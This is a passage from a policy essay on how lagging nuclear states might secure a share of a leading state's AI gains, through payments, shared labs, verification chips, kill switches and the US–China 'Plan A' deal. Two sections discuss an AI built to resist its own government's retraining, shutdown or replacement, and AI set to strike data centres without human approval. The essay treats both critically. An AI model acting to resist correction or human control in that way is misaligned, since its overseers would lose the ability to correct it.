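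Property rights protect foreign shareholders only while the leading state's government respects them. The United States and its allies froze about half of Russia's foreign reserves in 2022, and the leading state could do the same to foreign-held shares in its AI companies. It could also reduce the shares' value less openly, by taxing AI profits heavily or making the companies sell to the government at low prices. Foreign owners would then struggle to tell cheating from ordinary economic policy. The leading state's courts and voters would probably have little sympathy for a shareholder that had got its shares by threatening war.

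Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes tying ownership to control of the technology. Its model is Intelsat, through which governments jointly ran communications satellites. Member countries would invest in a single AGI project, earn returns on their shares, and ban all large training runs outside it. A leader that kept to the ban would have no separate project in which to get ahead. But the founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries that matter to the chip industry. Of these, only the United States and Britain have nuclear weapons. Other countries could join by invitation, but a government threatening war would be unlikely to receive one.

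### Data centres on the lagging state's soil

Davidson also suggests that middle powers build secure data centres at home with AI companies, in return for guaranteed access to the best models. He thinks this would strengthen the companies' position in disputes with the US government. American companies are already doing something similar in the Gulf. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* describes multibillion-dollar partnerships that put American cloud services, chips and models at the centre of AI plans in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

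Access to AI might be worth more to a lagging state than a payment. AI needs factories, workers, expertise and trusted brands to produce value, and Davidson notes that most of these are outside the United States. In what he presents as the optimistic case, several AI companies compete on price, and most of the value might go to the owners of these other inputs. If AI adds 100 to the output of a country's industry and the AI companies charge 20 for it, the country keeps 80 without any payment from the leader's government.

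If the leader ended the agreement, the lagging state could seize the data centre and its chips, but it would still need new chips, software and models. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* argues that national data centres move dependence on American technology "from one layer of the U.S. tech stack to another" rather than ending it. The leader could also cheat by keeping its best model at home. Inspectors could count the data centre's chips without learning anything about that model.

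How much this kind of access shifts power depends on what the lagging state can do with the chips. If it can run whatever it wants on them, it can design weapons and find better ways to hide its missiles. If it can run only filtered models under the leader's monitoring, its gains are mostly economic.

### A joint laboratory

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argues that the leading country could give its rival a copy of its model at almost no cost, since a model is software, and that neither would then have a military advantage from owning it. But a promise to share models is hard to believe, because either country could secretly build a better one and hand over the worse. The paper therefore proposes that the United States and China jointly run the best AI laboratory in the world.

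The laboratory would merge a leading company from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and both governments would direct their AI investment into it. It would train one model and adapt it into an American version and a Chinese version. The two countries would also split the computing power for running models about equally. Goldstein and Salib call this perhaps the most ambitious part of the plan but think it is necessary, because a country with 1/10,000th as much computing power could run only 1/10,000th as many copies of the model.

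An equal split would require the leader to give up a lot. According to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China about 15%. If they pooled their shares and divided them equally, each would have 45%, so the United States would give up two fifths of its capacity and China would triple its own. Goldstein and Salib propose splitting only the computing power used to run models, so the transfer under their plan would be smaller.

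At a joint laboratory, engineers from both countries would know how the shared model worked, but they could not see a secret project elsewhere. The arrangement protects the lagging state only while the laboratory stays ahead of other projects. Either country could undermine it by moving its best people and ideas to a national project, and the country hosting the laboratory could seize its machines.

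A joint laboratory would also transfer a great deal of power to the lagging state, which would keep what its engineers had learned even if the deal failed. Goldstein and Salib write that the only drawback of peace is "giving up a shot at ruling the world". A leading state nearly sure of winning the race might think that too much to give up. A smaller lagging state would also have little talent or computing power to contribute.

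### Chips that enforce the agreement

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building enforcement into AI chips. Each chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that could observe all data going in and out. This processor could prove to other states that a model had taken less than an agreed amount of computing power to train, without revealing how the model worked. It could also refuse to run a forbidden computation. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could also blow tiny fuses to ruin the chip.

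Such chips would allow the irrevocable private access to a leader's model that Aarne and Petrie describe. The chips could also block a large training run until several states had approved it. That would give the lagging state some control over the leader's AI development, which is a much larger concession than access to a finished model.

Petrie and colleagues suggest that each chip's second processor could require an update about every three months and stop the chip if none arrived. If only the leader could issue these updates, it could end supposedly permanent access by withholding one. The lagging state would therefore want several governments to control the updates. Petrie and colleagues describe a system in which rule changes need the signatures of certain key states or a large majority. Even then, the leader could refuse to share its next model.

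Petrie and colleagues estimate that a chip-based agreement would be stable under three conditions. A country that broke it would have at most a 75% chance of winning the AI race, the race would carry at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and winning would be no more than about 1.5 times as good as keeping the agreement. These figures roughly fit a simple calculation. If keeping the agreement is worth 1, and both losing the race and catastrophe are worth 0, breaking it is worth

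0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01.

A leader with a 95% chance of winning would break the agreement if winning were only about 1.2 times as good as keeping it. Such an agreement is therefore much more stable between near equals than between a leader and a state far behind it.

Even this system could not bind every country permanently. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that states that can make chips could gradually leave the system by making some without the second processor. The leader or its allies could probably do this, but most lagging states could not. It could also take years to develop enclosures that a determined government could not break into.

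Some promises would be hard to check even with very secure chips. Data from the processor can show that a model is looking for weaknesses in a computer system, but not whether its user wants to repair or exploit them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack 2025) finds that detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons face severe political obstacles. A lagging state would particularly want to check such devices, because they could include underwater drones that hunt its submarines.

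### Kill switches

Davidson worries that the United States might honour a deal to exchange chips for models only until it had superintelligence and no longer needed its allies' chips. He proposes giving the allies kill switches that would let them destroy American data centres if they lost access to the models. He credits the idea to the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed scenarios about AI. A related proposal is to put the data centres somewhere easy to attack, such as space.

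A kill switch would remain useful as the leader became richer, because the leader would have more to lose if its data centres were destroyed. A threat to use it, like a threat of sabotage, is also easier to believe than a threat of nuclear war. A state that has already lost access to the leader's AI would lose little more by destroying the data centres, apart from whatever the leader did in response.

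But the holder could also use the switch to demand more. If the data centres bring in 1,000 a year and the agreed share is 100, the leader would rather pay 300 than lose them, so the holder could use a switch meant to protect the 100 to extort another 200.

Dividing control of the switch among several states would make abuse less likely and a response to real violations more likely. Suppose five states each hold a key, and any three keys together work the switch. If each state has a 10% chance of wanting to abuse the switch in a given year, and they decide independently, the chance that at least three want to is under 1%. If each has an 80% chance of responding to a real violation, at least three will respond about 94% of the time. Allies influence one another, so both real figures would be less favourable.

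The leader might also secretly disable the switch or build data centres without one. And it would have to trust the other states' security, since hackers who got hold of the keys could destroy much of its economy.

### AI that refuses to crush other states

Davidson's other way to bind a leader is a superintelligence that would refuse to crush other countries. That alone would give a lagging state security but no share of the leader's income. In his bolder version, which also guarantees equal access to the best models, the AI would have to deliver the share too.

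Davidson also gives the main argument against his own proposal. For the promise to bind, the United States must be unable to break it. It could try to retrain the AI, turn it off or replace it with a more powerful one, pass new laws, or have its army destroy the data centres. The AI would need enough military and political power to withstand all of this, and no government could then recover that power. Davidson calls this an "insane degree of irrevocable hand-off to AI" and says it might be deeply unpopular with Americans.

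It would also be very hard to verify. Besides examining how the developers had trained the AI, inspectors would have to determine whether people and other AI systems could still overpower it, which Davidson compares to predicting who would win a civil war. He expects governments to hand over control gradually, with no clear point after which humans could no longer take it back. A lagging state would therefore never know exactly when it had become safe.

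In the meantime, Davidson suggests that countries press for transparency about how the US government's most powerful AI systems are supposed to behave, and for military AI that obeys international law. The United States could still reverse these measures, which makes them easier to adopt but weaker as guarantees.

### The US–China deal in Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the project, explains that both governments would control the supply of new AI chips, find the existing ones, and move them to data centres that each side could inspect. The project estimates that they could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country secretly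 using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

The United States and China would raise the limit on AI capabilities together, and the resulting models would be available to everyone in the world. The two countries would also confine economic growth from AI to special zones that both could monitor. Without this restriction, if the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, the American economy's size relative to China's would increase about ninefold in ten years.

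Other countries would receive data centres, access to the models and a share of the wealth in return for following the rules, but they would have almost no vote. *Introducing Plan A* calls this offer a nice gesture that is not strictly necessary, because no other country could do much with AI. A third country with nuclear weapons might think it was owed more, but the United States and China would decide whether to give the share or take it away.

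The deal relies on "mutually assured compute destruction". Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* explains and criticizes this arrangement. Nearly all American data centres would be in Mongolia, close to China, and nearly all Chinese ones would be in Canada. The chips would need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep running. If either country detected cheating, it could stop sending the messages and destroy the other's data centres.

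The penalty has to be this drastic because the world would keep building data centres during the slowdown. Computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make a runaway improvement in AI about five times faster. A runaway improvement that would have taken a year without the deal could therefore take about a day if the deal collapsed in 2040.

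Even a few days might therefore be too long to detect a violation and respond to it. But the main concern in Forethought's essay is that neither government would carry out the threat. Fear of retaliation prevents nuclear attacks, but here it would discourage China from punishing an American violation, because the United States would destroy China's data centres in return. China would also have to destroy American chip factories and robots to stop the United States from rebuilding, so the two countries would lose most of their physical economies.

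The penalty would also hurt the lagging side more. Under Plan A, the United States would have 35% of the world's computing power in 2040 and China 20%. The United States would hold 80% of the chips in protected storage and China 8%. If each side destroyed the other's data centres, the American advantage would grow from less than 2:1 to 10:1.

The essay suggests programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb the data centres without human approval after a violation. That would make the threat more believable, but, much like Davidson's plan, it would also give AI a power that governments might be unable to take back in time.

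*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an online critique, objects that the scenario's plan has no procedure for settling disputes short of destruction. In one episode, the two presidents threaten and yell at each other over a new training method until they agree to ban it. The critique also argues that experts would probably disagree about whether a country had cheated, and that a country whose economy depended less on AI might start the destruction to gain an advantage. One of the scenario's authors replied that he would welcome a better procedure, but that even a loose agreement would improve on the present situation.

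Both governments would also have to accept the deal. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Washington would be most likely to reject the concessions China would most want, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. China would also keep what it learned from the shared algorithms if the deal broke down.

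Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing an interview with project leader Daniel Kokotajlo, report that his team puts the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5% to 20%. *Introducing Plan A* predicts that the deal will eventually fall apart if it goes on too long. It cites the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which barely lasted two years, and the New START treaty between the United States and Russia, which expired in 2026.

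### The Non-Proliferation Treaty as a model

The Non-Proliferation Treaty combined restraint with access to civilian nuclear technology. In an AI version, lagging states would agree not to train the most advanced models, and the leader would give them access to its own. Justen describes a similar proposal, Cullen O'Keefe's Chips for Peace. Under it, a coalition of states adopts safety rules, limits the spread of dangerous AI, and shares benefits to compensate members for the burden. Kokotajlo also sees a parallel with the treaty, since in both cases a leading power restrains itself to get a deal.

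The leader could withdraw access to its models, and the lagging state could leave the agreement and restart its own programme, as North Korea did with its reactor. Inspectors could watch for large data centres and shipments of chips. But unlike most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a lagging state that already had nuclear weapons would be asking for a share of AI's benefits while keeping its arsenal, and could offer only to hold back on AI.

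Restraint would also require a greater sacrifice than it did with nuclear weapons. As Goldstein and Salib point out, a country that builds fewer warheads can spend the money on housing or schools, while one that gives up advanced AI also loses its civilian benefits. A lagging state would accept the deal only if it trusted the leader to keep supplying AI, and Ukraine's experience suggests that states should be cautious about relying on promises from stronger ones.

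Civilian and military uses are also hard to separate. Justen warns that Atoms for Peace, the American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology from the 1950s, may have contributed to the spread of nuclear weapons. A general-purpose AI model can help with both medicine and weapons design, so it would probably be even harder than a reactor to limit to peaceful uses.

Justen notes that offering to reward states for slowing their AI programmes might also lead them to speed up first to improve their bargaining position.

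### The settlements and the three commitment problems

The table gives a rough judgment of how each settlement would handle the leader breaking its promise, the lagging state demanding more, and transfers that shift power.

| Settlement | If the leader reneges | If the lagging state demands more | Shift in power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly payments | No protection beyond the lagging state's own threats | Leader can stop paying | Small |
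| Shares in AI companies | Leader's courts may protect owners, but its government can freeze or tax the shares | War would destroy the shares' value, a mild deterrent | Small, unless shares carry control |
| Data centres on the lagging state's soil | It can seize the chips but not get new models | Leader can withhold new models | Depends on limits on use |
| Joint laboratory | It keeps its know-how but may miss a secret project | Leader cannot take back the know-how | Large |
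| Chips that give private access to a model | Access continues if several states control updates | Leader can withhold the next model | Moderate |
| Chips that need several states' approval | Other states can block training until the leader makes unrestricted chips | Each state can ask for a reward for approving | Large |
| Kill switches | Heavy penalty, if the holders would use it | Makes new demands easier, unless several states must agree | Large |
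| AI that refuses to crush other states | Strong protection, but only if no government can undo it | No direct effect on demands for income | From the leader's government to the AI |
| Plan A | Heavy penalty, but the lagging side would suffer more from using it | Either side can threaten destruction | Large, and the leader cannot take back shared algorithms |
| Technology in exchange for restraint | Lagging state can restart its AI programme, but from further behind | Encourages states to build programmes they can trade away | Moderate to large, because civilian AI has military uses |

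## The bargaining positions of China, Russia and the smaller nuclear powers

In late 2026 the United States leads in AI and China is close behind. The other seven nuclear-armed states train no models that compete with the best. The nuclear force figures below are estimates for January 2026 from *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The last two columns are rough judgments.

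| State | Usable warheads | Forces that are hard to find | AI | Leverage other than nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,700 | 14 missile submarines | Leads | Most of the world's AI chips, largest economy |
| China | 620 | 6 missile submarines, mobile launchers | Close behind | Rare earths, factories, home market |
| Russia | 4,400 | 13 missile submarines, mobile launchers | Very little | Oil and gas |
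| Britain | 225 | 4 missile submarines, at least one always at sea | Strong laboratories, mostly American-owned | Researchers, chip design, American alliance |
| France | 290 | 4 missile submarines | Some companies, behind the best | A voice in EU trade policy, American alliance |
| India | 190 | Up to 3 working missile submarines, occasional patrols | No leading models | Large market, software engineers |
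| Pakistan | 170 | Mobile launchers | No leading models | Ties with China and Saudi Arabia |
| Israel | 90 | 5 submarines that may carry nuclear cruise missiles | Strong technology sector, no leading models | American alliance |
| North Korea | 60 | Mobile launchers | No leading models | Very little |

A lagging state can directly threaten the leader only with weapons that can reach it. India's longest-range missiles in service can fly a little over 5,000 km, Israel's about 4,000 km and Pakistan's about 2,000 km, so none of them could hit the American mainland if fired from home. North Korea has tested missiles with enough range, but Kristensen and Korda know of no public evidence that it has a working warhead for them. Only Russia, China, Britain and France can clearly threaten American cities, and Britain and France are American allies.

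The other four would have to threaten American bases or partners near them. Their position would change if China overtook the United States in AI. According to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), India is focusing increasingly on weapons that can reach all of China.

### China's other leverage

China has its own AI industry, so it has more use for chips than for a yearly payment. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, met Communist Party advisers, AI laboratory directors and security strategists in Beijing in 2026. In *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an opinion article in Townhall, he writes that they complained about American export controls, limits on using American chips remotely, and the blacklisting of Chinese companies, always in that order, and then asked to talk less about competition and more about managing risk.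 Beall wants tighter controls and took the complaints as a sign that the controls were working.

The United States has sometimes relaxed its controls for a price. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China its H200 chip, a generation behind its best, if the US government got a quarter of the revenue. In November 2026 he suggested that China might be able to buy the newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. In both cases the lagging state would pay the leader for ageing technology.

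China's strongest leverage is probably its control of rare earths, minerals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. The United States wants China to ease its export limits, but shipments are still far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025, according to HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*. It quotes Dan Wang of the consultancy Eurasia Group, who thinks China has already won some easing of the technology embargo. Trump put off tougher chip limits before visiting China in November, and told reporters it would be unwise to insult the country just before arriving.

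But this leverage has not won China the best chips. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* describes a new American rule, announced on 16 November, that requires licences for shipping advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The rule aims to stop Chinese companies from using the chips in data centres there. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt. China threatened countermeasures, and the rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

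Even so, China can use rare earths far more easily than nuclear weapons. It can hold back some exports for a month, see what happens and then resume them, losing some sales. The United States believes the threat because China has already carried it out. The main weakness is that other countries can open mines and refineries, so this leverage may shrink while the American lead in AI grows.

A nuclear threat over chips would also break with decades of Chinese policy. China says it will never use nuclear weapons first, and repeated this in an official paper in November 2025. Such a threat would alarm China's neighbours, and might lead Japan or South Korea to build their own nuclear weapons.

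China's nuclear weapons protect it while it applies economic pressure. Kristensen and Korda estimate that its arsenal grew from 600 to 620 warheads during 2025, and that China already has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than Russia or the United States. China is also building an early-warning system. The US Defense Department thinks China's satellites can detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three or four minutes. That warning would let China fire its missiles before an attack destroyed them, but its leaders would have only minutes to recognize a false alarm.

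*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that the United States probably could not overcome China's deterrent, even if it won the race to AGI. China could use its own AI to automate its factories, protect its leaders from manipulation and develop new weapons. This depends on China staying fairly close behind. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* (80,000 Hours, 2026), Leicht, of the Carnegie Endowment, estimates that the companies following the leading American ones are about four months behind, and he expects the gap to grow. The followers learn partly by studying the leading models, and the American companies are starting to restrict access to those models.

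China therefore has little need to make nuclear threats for now. It would have more reason to consider them if it lost its leverage over supplies and fell far behind in AI, but by then its deterrent might also be less secure.

### What the United States and China are discussing

In September 2026 the United States and China announced regular talks on AI. The White House calls them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for the technology, and China calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are otherwise almost the same. The two sides will exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

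On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping people in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the Shenzhen summit, he said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account was vaguer. The state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), said that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control.

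None of this would give China a share of American gains. A channel for incidents should make a crisis less likely to escalate. That is good for both countries, but it also removes some of the shared risk that brinkmanship depends on. A promise to keep people involved in military decisions might reassure a government that feared an AI-directed first strike, if it could check that the other side was keeping the promise.

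Any American promise could also be short-lived, because the next Congress or president may want different terms. China therefore faces a milder version of the commitment problem. Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, and Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that Trump now had less room to deliver what he had promised.

China has also argued for sharing AI as a matter of principle. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organization for AI cooperation and said China was willing to help poorer countries. A country that lags in AI gives up little by making such proposals. They could win China support abroad, but they put little direct pressure on the United States.

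Official statements are a poor guide to whether any government has linked nuclear weapons to access to AI. Chip controls were among the most closely watched issues before the Shenzhen summit, and Trump told reporters that he and Xi had talked about AI, but the Chinese summary of the meeting did not mention chips. If governments leave out a well-known trade dispute, they would probably leave out a hint about nuclear weapons too. A government might also avoid threatening publicly so that it could back down without embarrassment.

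### Russia

Russia is the clearest test of the argument. It has more usable warheads than any other country, almost no ability to compete in AI, and an economy that depends heavily on oil and gas. If nuclear weapons alone were enough to secure a share of AI's gains, Russia should be able to secure one.

In 2017 President Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. He added that if Russia led, it would share its knowledge with other countries, as it does with nuclear technology. Russia has since fallen far behind, and neither the United States nor China has promised to share its knowledge with Russia.

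Russia's deterrent would probably outlast that of any other state without strong AI. Its submarines can carry up to 208 missiles, and some of its land-based missiles move by road. Russia is also testing Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile that Russia says flew 14,000 km in October 2025. It could approach from directions that a missile defence does not cover. But the deterrent also needs a working industry. Kristensen and Korda write that Russia's new heavy missile, Sarmat, is more than eight years late and has failed most of its tests, and that sanctions seem to have slowed the modernization of Russia's nuclear forces. A much richer state that leads in AI could make the deterrent harder to maintain for decades without attacking it.

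Russia would also struggle to find a point at which to threaten war. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a scenario in which the United States and China fill their territory with factories that build more factories. Russia's economic influence would shrink until the country had only the "binary and unreliable" influence of its nuclear weapons. Its losses in any single year would not justify a nuclear war, and nobody would have attacked Russia.

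Still, Russia has ways to raise the risk of war without starting one. Many of its missiles can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads, so a country under attack may not know which kind is coming. Kristensen and Korda warn that this confusion could accidentally turn a conventional war into a nuclear one. Russia has fired one such missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine with conventional warheads, and has stationed others in Belarus. In 2024 it also revised its nuclear doctrine, apparently widening the circumstances for nuclear use.

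Russia could create a confrontation in Europe and offer to end it in return for technology. But it also wants territory in Ukraine, a weaker NATO and an end to sanctions, and it can press only a limited number of demands at once. It would probably use its nuclear leverage for those other aims first, since its government has already gone to war over some of them.

China might be a better source of AI for Russia. According to the same essay, Russia's economy and armed forces will eventually become obsolete unless a country such as China supplies computing power and advanced models. China would have reasons to do so even if Russia made no threat, since Russia sells it energy and keeps American forces busy in Europe. Russia would then depend on a supplier that could cut it off, and a nuclear threat against China would be no more believable than one against the United States.

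Russia might do better by playing the United States and China off against each other. In November 2026 Putin met Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, the first summit of the three countries. Trump had pushed for the meeting, which produced a declaration on peace that analysts called vague. Russia's arsenal probably helped it get invited, as it may have helped it join the G8, but the war in Ukraine would also explain the invitation.

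### Britain and France

Britain and France have the weapons to threaten the United States but almost no reason to do so, because both depend on it for protection. Britain also depends on it for Trident missiles, having bought the right to 58 from a pool it shares with the US Navy. If Britain threatened the United States, it could still fire the missiles already on its submarines, but it would struggle to maintain them for long without American help.

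France makes its own missiles and warheads. In March 2026 President Macron announced that France would build more warheads and stop disclosing how many it has. France and Britain had agreed in July 2025 that they could coordinate their nuclear forces. The agreement was part of a wider defence plan that includes joint work on AI, so the two governments already discuss both subjects together. They do so as partners, without making demands of the country leading in AI.

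The British and French nuclear forces are small. Each submarine carries at most 16 missiles, and at times each country may have only one submarine at sea. The huge missile defence that Pimpale thinks a superpower could afford might stop that many. France could build more submarines, but a country with much better AI could probably improve its defences faster.

Davidson therefore looks mostly to other kinds of leverage for such countries. Besides the deals over chips and data centres, he suggests that they use American AI so widely that AI companies would lose a great deal by cutting them off. He also wants them to support American foreign policy, which would give the United States a reason to keep them strong. If it still refused them access, he thinks they should be willing to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China instead. He admits that this is far outside what politicians would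 consider today.

Turning to China would be a much more believable outside option for Britain than nuclear war. Suppose Britain's cooperation adds 100 to American gains, and Britain would normally get 50 for it. If China offered Britain 70 to change sides, the United States would have to offer about 70 to keep it. But if Britain would also lose 40 from American tariffs and the end of intelligence sharing, the Chinese offer would be worth only 30, and the United States could ignore it.

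China would have to want what Britain and France can offer. Dutch companies make the most advanced chip-making machines, South Korean companies make much of the memory, and Taiwanese companies make most of the best chips. Britain and France, the two allies with nuclear weapons, therefore have much less leverage over AI than these three allies, which have no nuclear weapons. A coalition could combine nuclear weapons with leverage over AI, but the Netherlands might not want to risk its best industry for British access to AI.

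A reader of Davidson's piece pointed out that Britain could take over Google DeepMind and the chip designer Arm, which are both British companies. Britain would probably get less than it hoped for, because DeepMind's researchers could leave and its models need computers that belong to Google.

Leicht recommends negotiating with American AI companies instead of the US government. Like Davidson, he wants European countries to build data centres for the companies, but in return for a specific guarantee that any model on sale in America would also be on sale in Europe. If Washington later tried to cut Europe off, some of the richest companies in the world would lobby against it to protect their investments. This plan would not use nuclear weapons as leverage, and an open threat would make the companies less willing to invest.

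He also wants governments to keep the industries AI depends on. Even when AI can design new medicines and machines, someone will still have to test and produce them. He warns that American investors understand the value of European factories better than European governments do, and that selling a robotics factory for a few billion dollars now could mean giving up a stake in the AI economy for decades. The factories also need modernizing, or the United States will build its own.

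If these measures failed, Leicht thinks the only real protection would be for American allies to build a leading model themselves. He estimates that this would cost about $500 billion over four years, plus $100 billion for every six months of delay. The project would need around three million advanced chips, nearly all from Nvidia, and, at first, American AI to help write its software. The United States could withhold both, impose tariffs or stop sharing intelligence. The allies could respond by threatening to withhold Dutch chipmaking machines and South Korean memory chips until the United States let them buy the chips they needed.

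Leicht expects that countries probably won't build their own model. No finance ministry wants to borrow for a project with no clear way to earn the money back. But the $500 billion estimate helps show how much access to leading AI might be worth. Countries that could build a model for that amount would have little reason to run even a small risk of nuclear war to obtain one.

In the worst outcome Leicht describes, a dominant power annexes or discards the countries left behind. He fears that European countries might be unable to refuse demands for land, resources or military bases. A deterrent that still worked would help Britain and France refuse such demands, but it would not help a country that the dominant power no longer needed to trade with.

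### India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea

According to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, the smaller nuclear powers would be much easier than Russia for a leader in AI to dominate. They have fewer warheads and fewer ways to deliver them, and most depend more on trade with stronger countries.

India is in the best position of these four, mainly for non-nuclear reasons. It has a huge market, many software engineers, and a rivalry with China that makes it useful to the United States. Its submarine force is still young. Kristensen and Korda estimate that one submarine may occasionally patrol with about 12 warheads, on missiles with a range of only 700 km. If China became the leader in AI, India could make a much more direct nuclear threat, though China could reply with a far larger arsenal.

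Pakistan may be able to sell nuclear protection to a rich partner. In September 2025 it signed a defence agreement with Saudi Arabia, and its defence minister suggested that its nuclear capabilities would be available to the Saudis. He also reportedly said that nuclear weapons were "not on the radar" of the agreement, so outsiders cannot be sure what it covers. Saudi Arabia is building large AI data centres with American companies. Pakistan could ask for money or computing power in return for protection, which Saudi Arabia, unlike the United States, would have a reason to buy.

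Pakistan's experience also shows how much pressure a nuclear state may tolerate. In May 2025 India used conventional weapons to attack Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles. Both governments took care to keep the fighting from becoming nuclear. Because Pakistan did not use nuclear weapons in response, few governments would believe that it would use them over AI income.

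Israel has never acknowledged having nuclear weapons, so it could not openly bargain with them without abandoning a decades-old policy. It has a strong technology sector and close ties to the United States, and could probably get American AI more easily through those ties than through nuclear threats.

North Korea has the most experience of getting paid for nuclear restraint, and the least else to offer. It has about 60 warheads and enough material for at least 30 more, and it says it aims to expand its arsenal "exponentially". It is more dangerous than it was in 1994, but a promise to stop would also be harder to believe, which is the trade-off Volpe describes. China supplies most of its oil, along with food and most other imports, and could punish it for starting a crisis that China did not want. North Korea could still ask for modest things, such as food, medicine or power stations, which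 a very rich leading state might give in return for a halt to missile tests.
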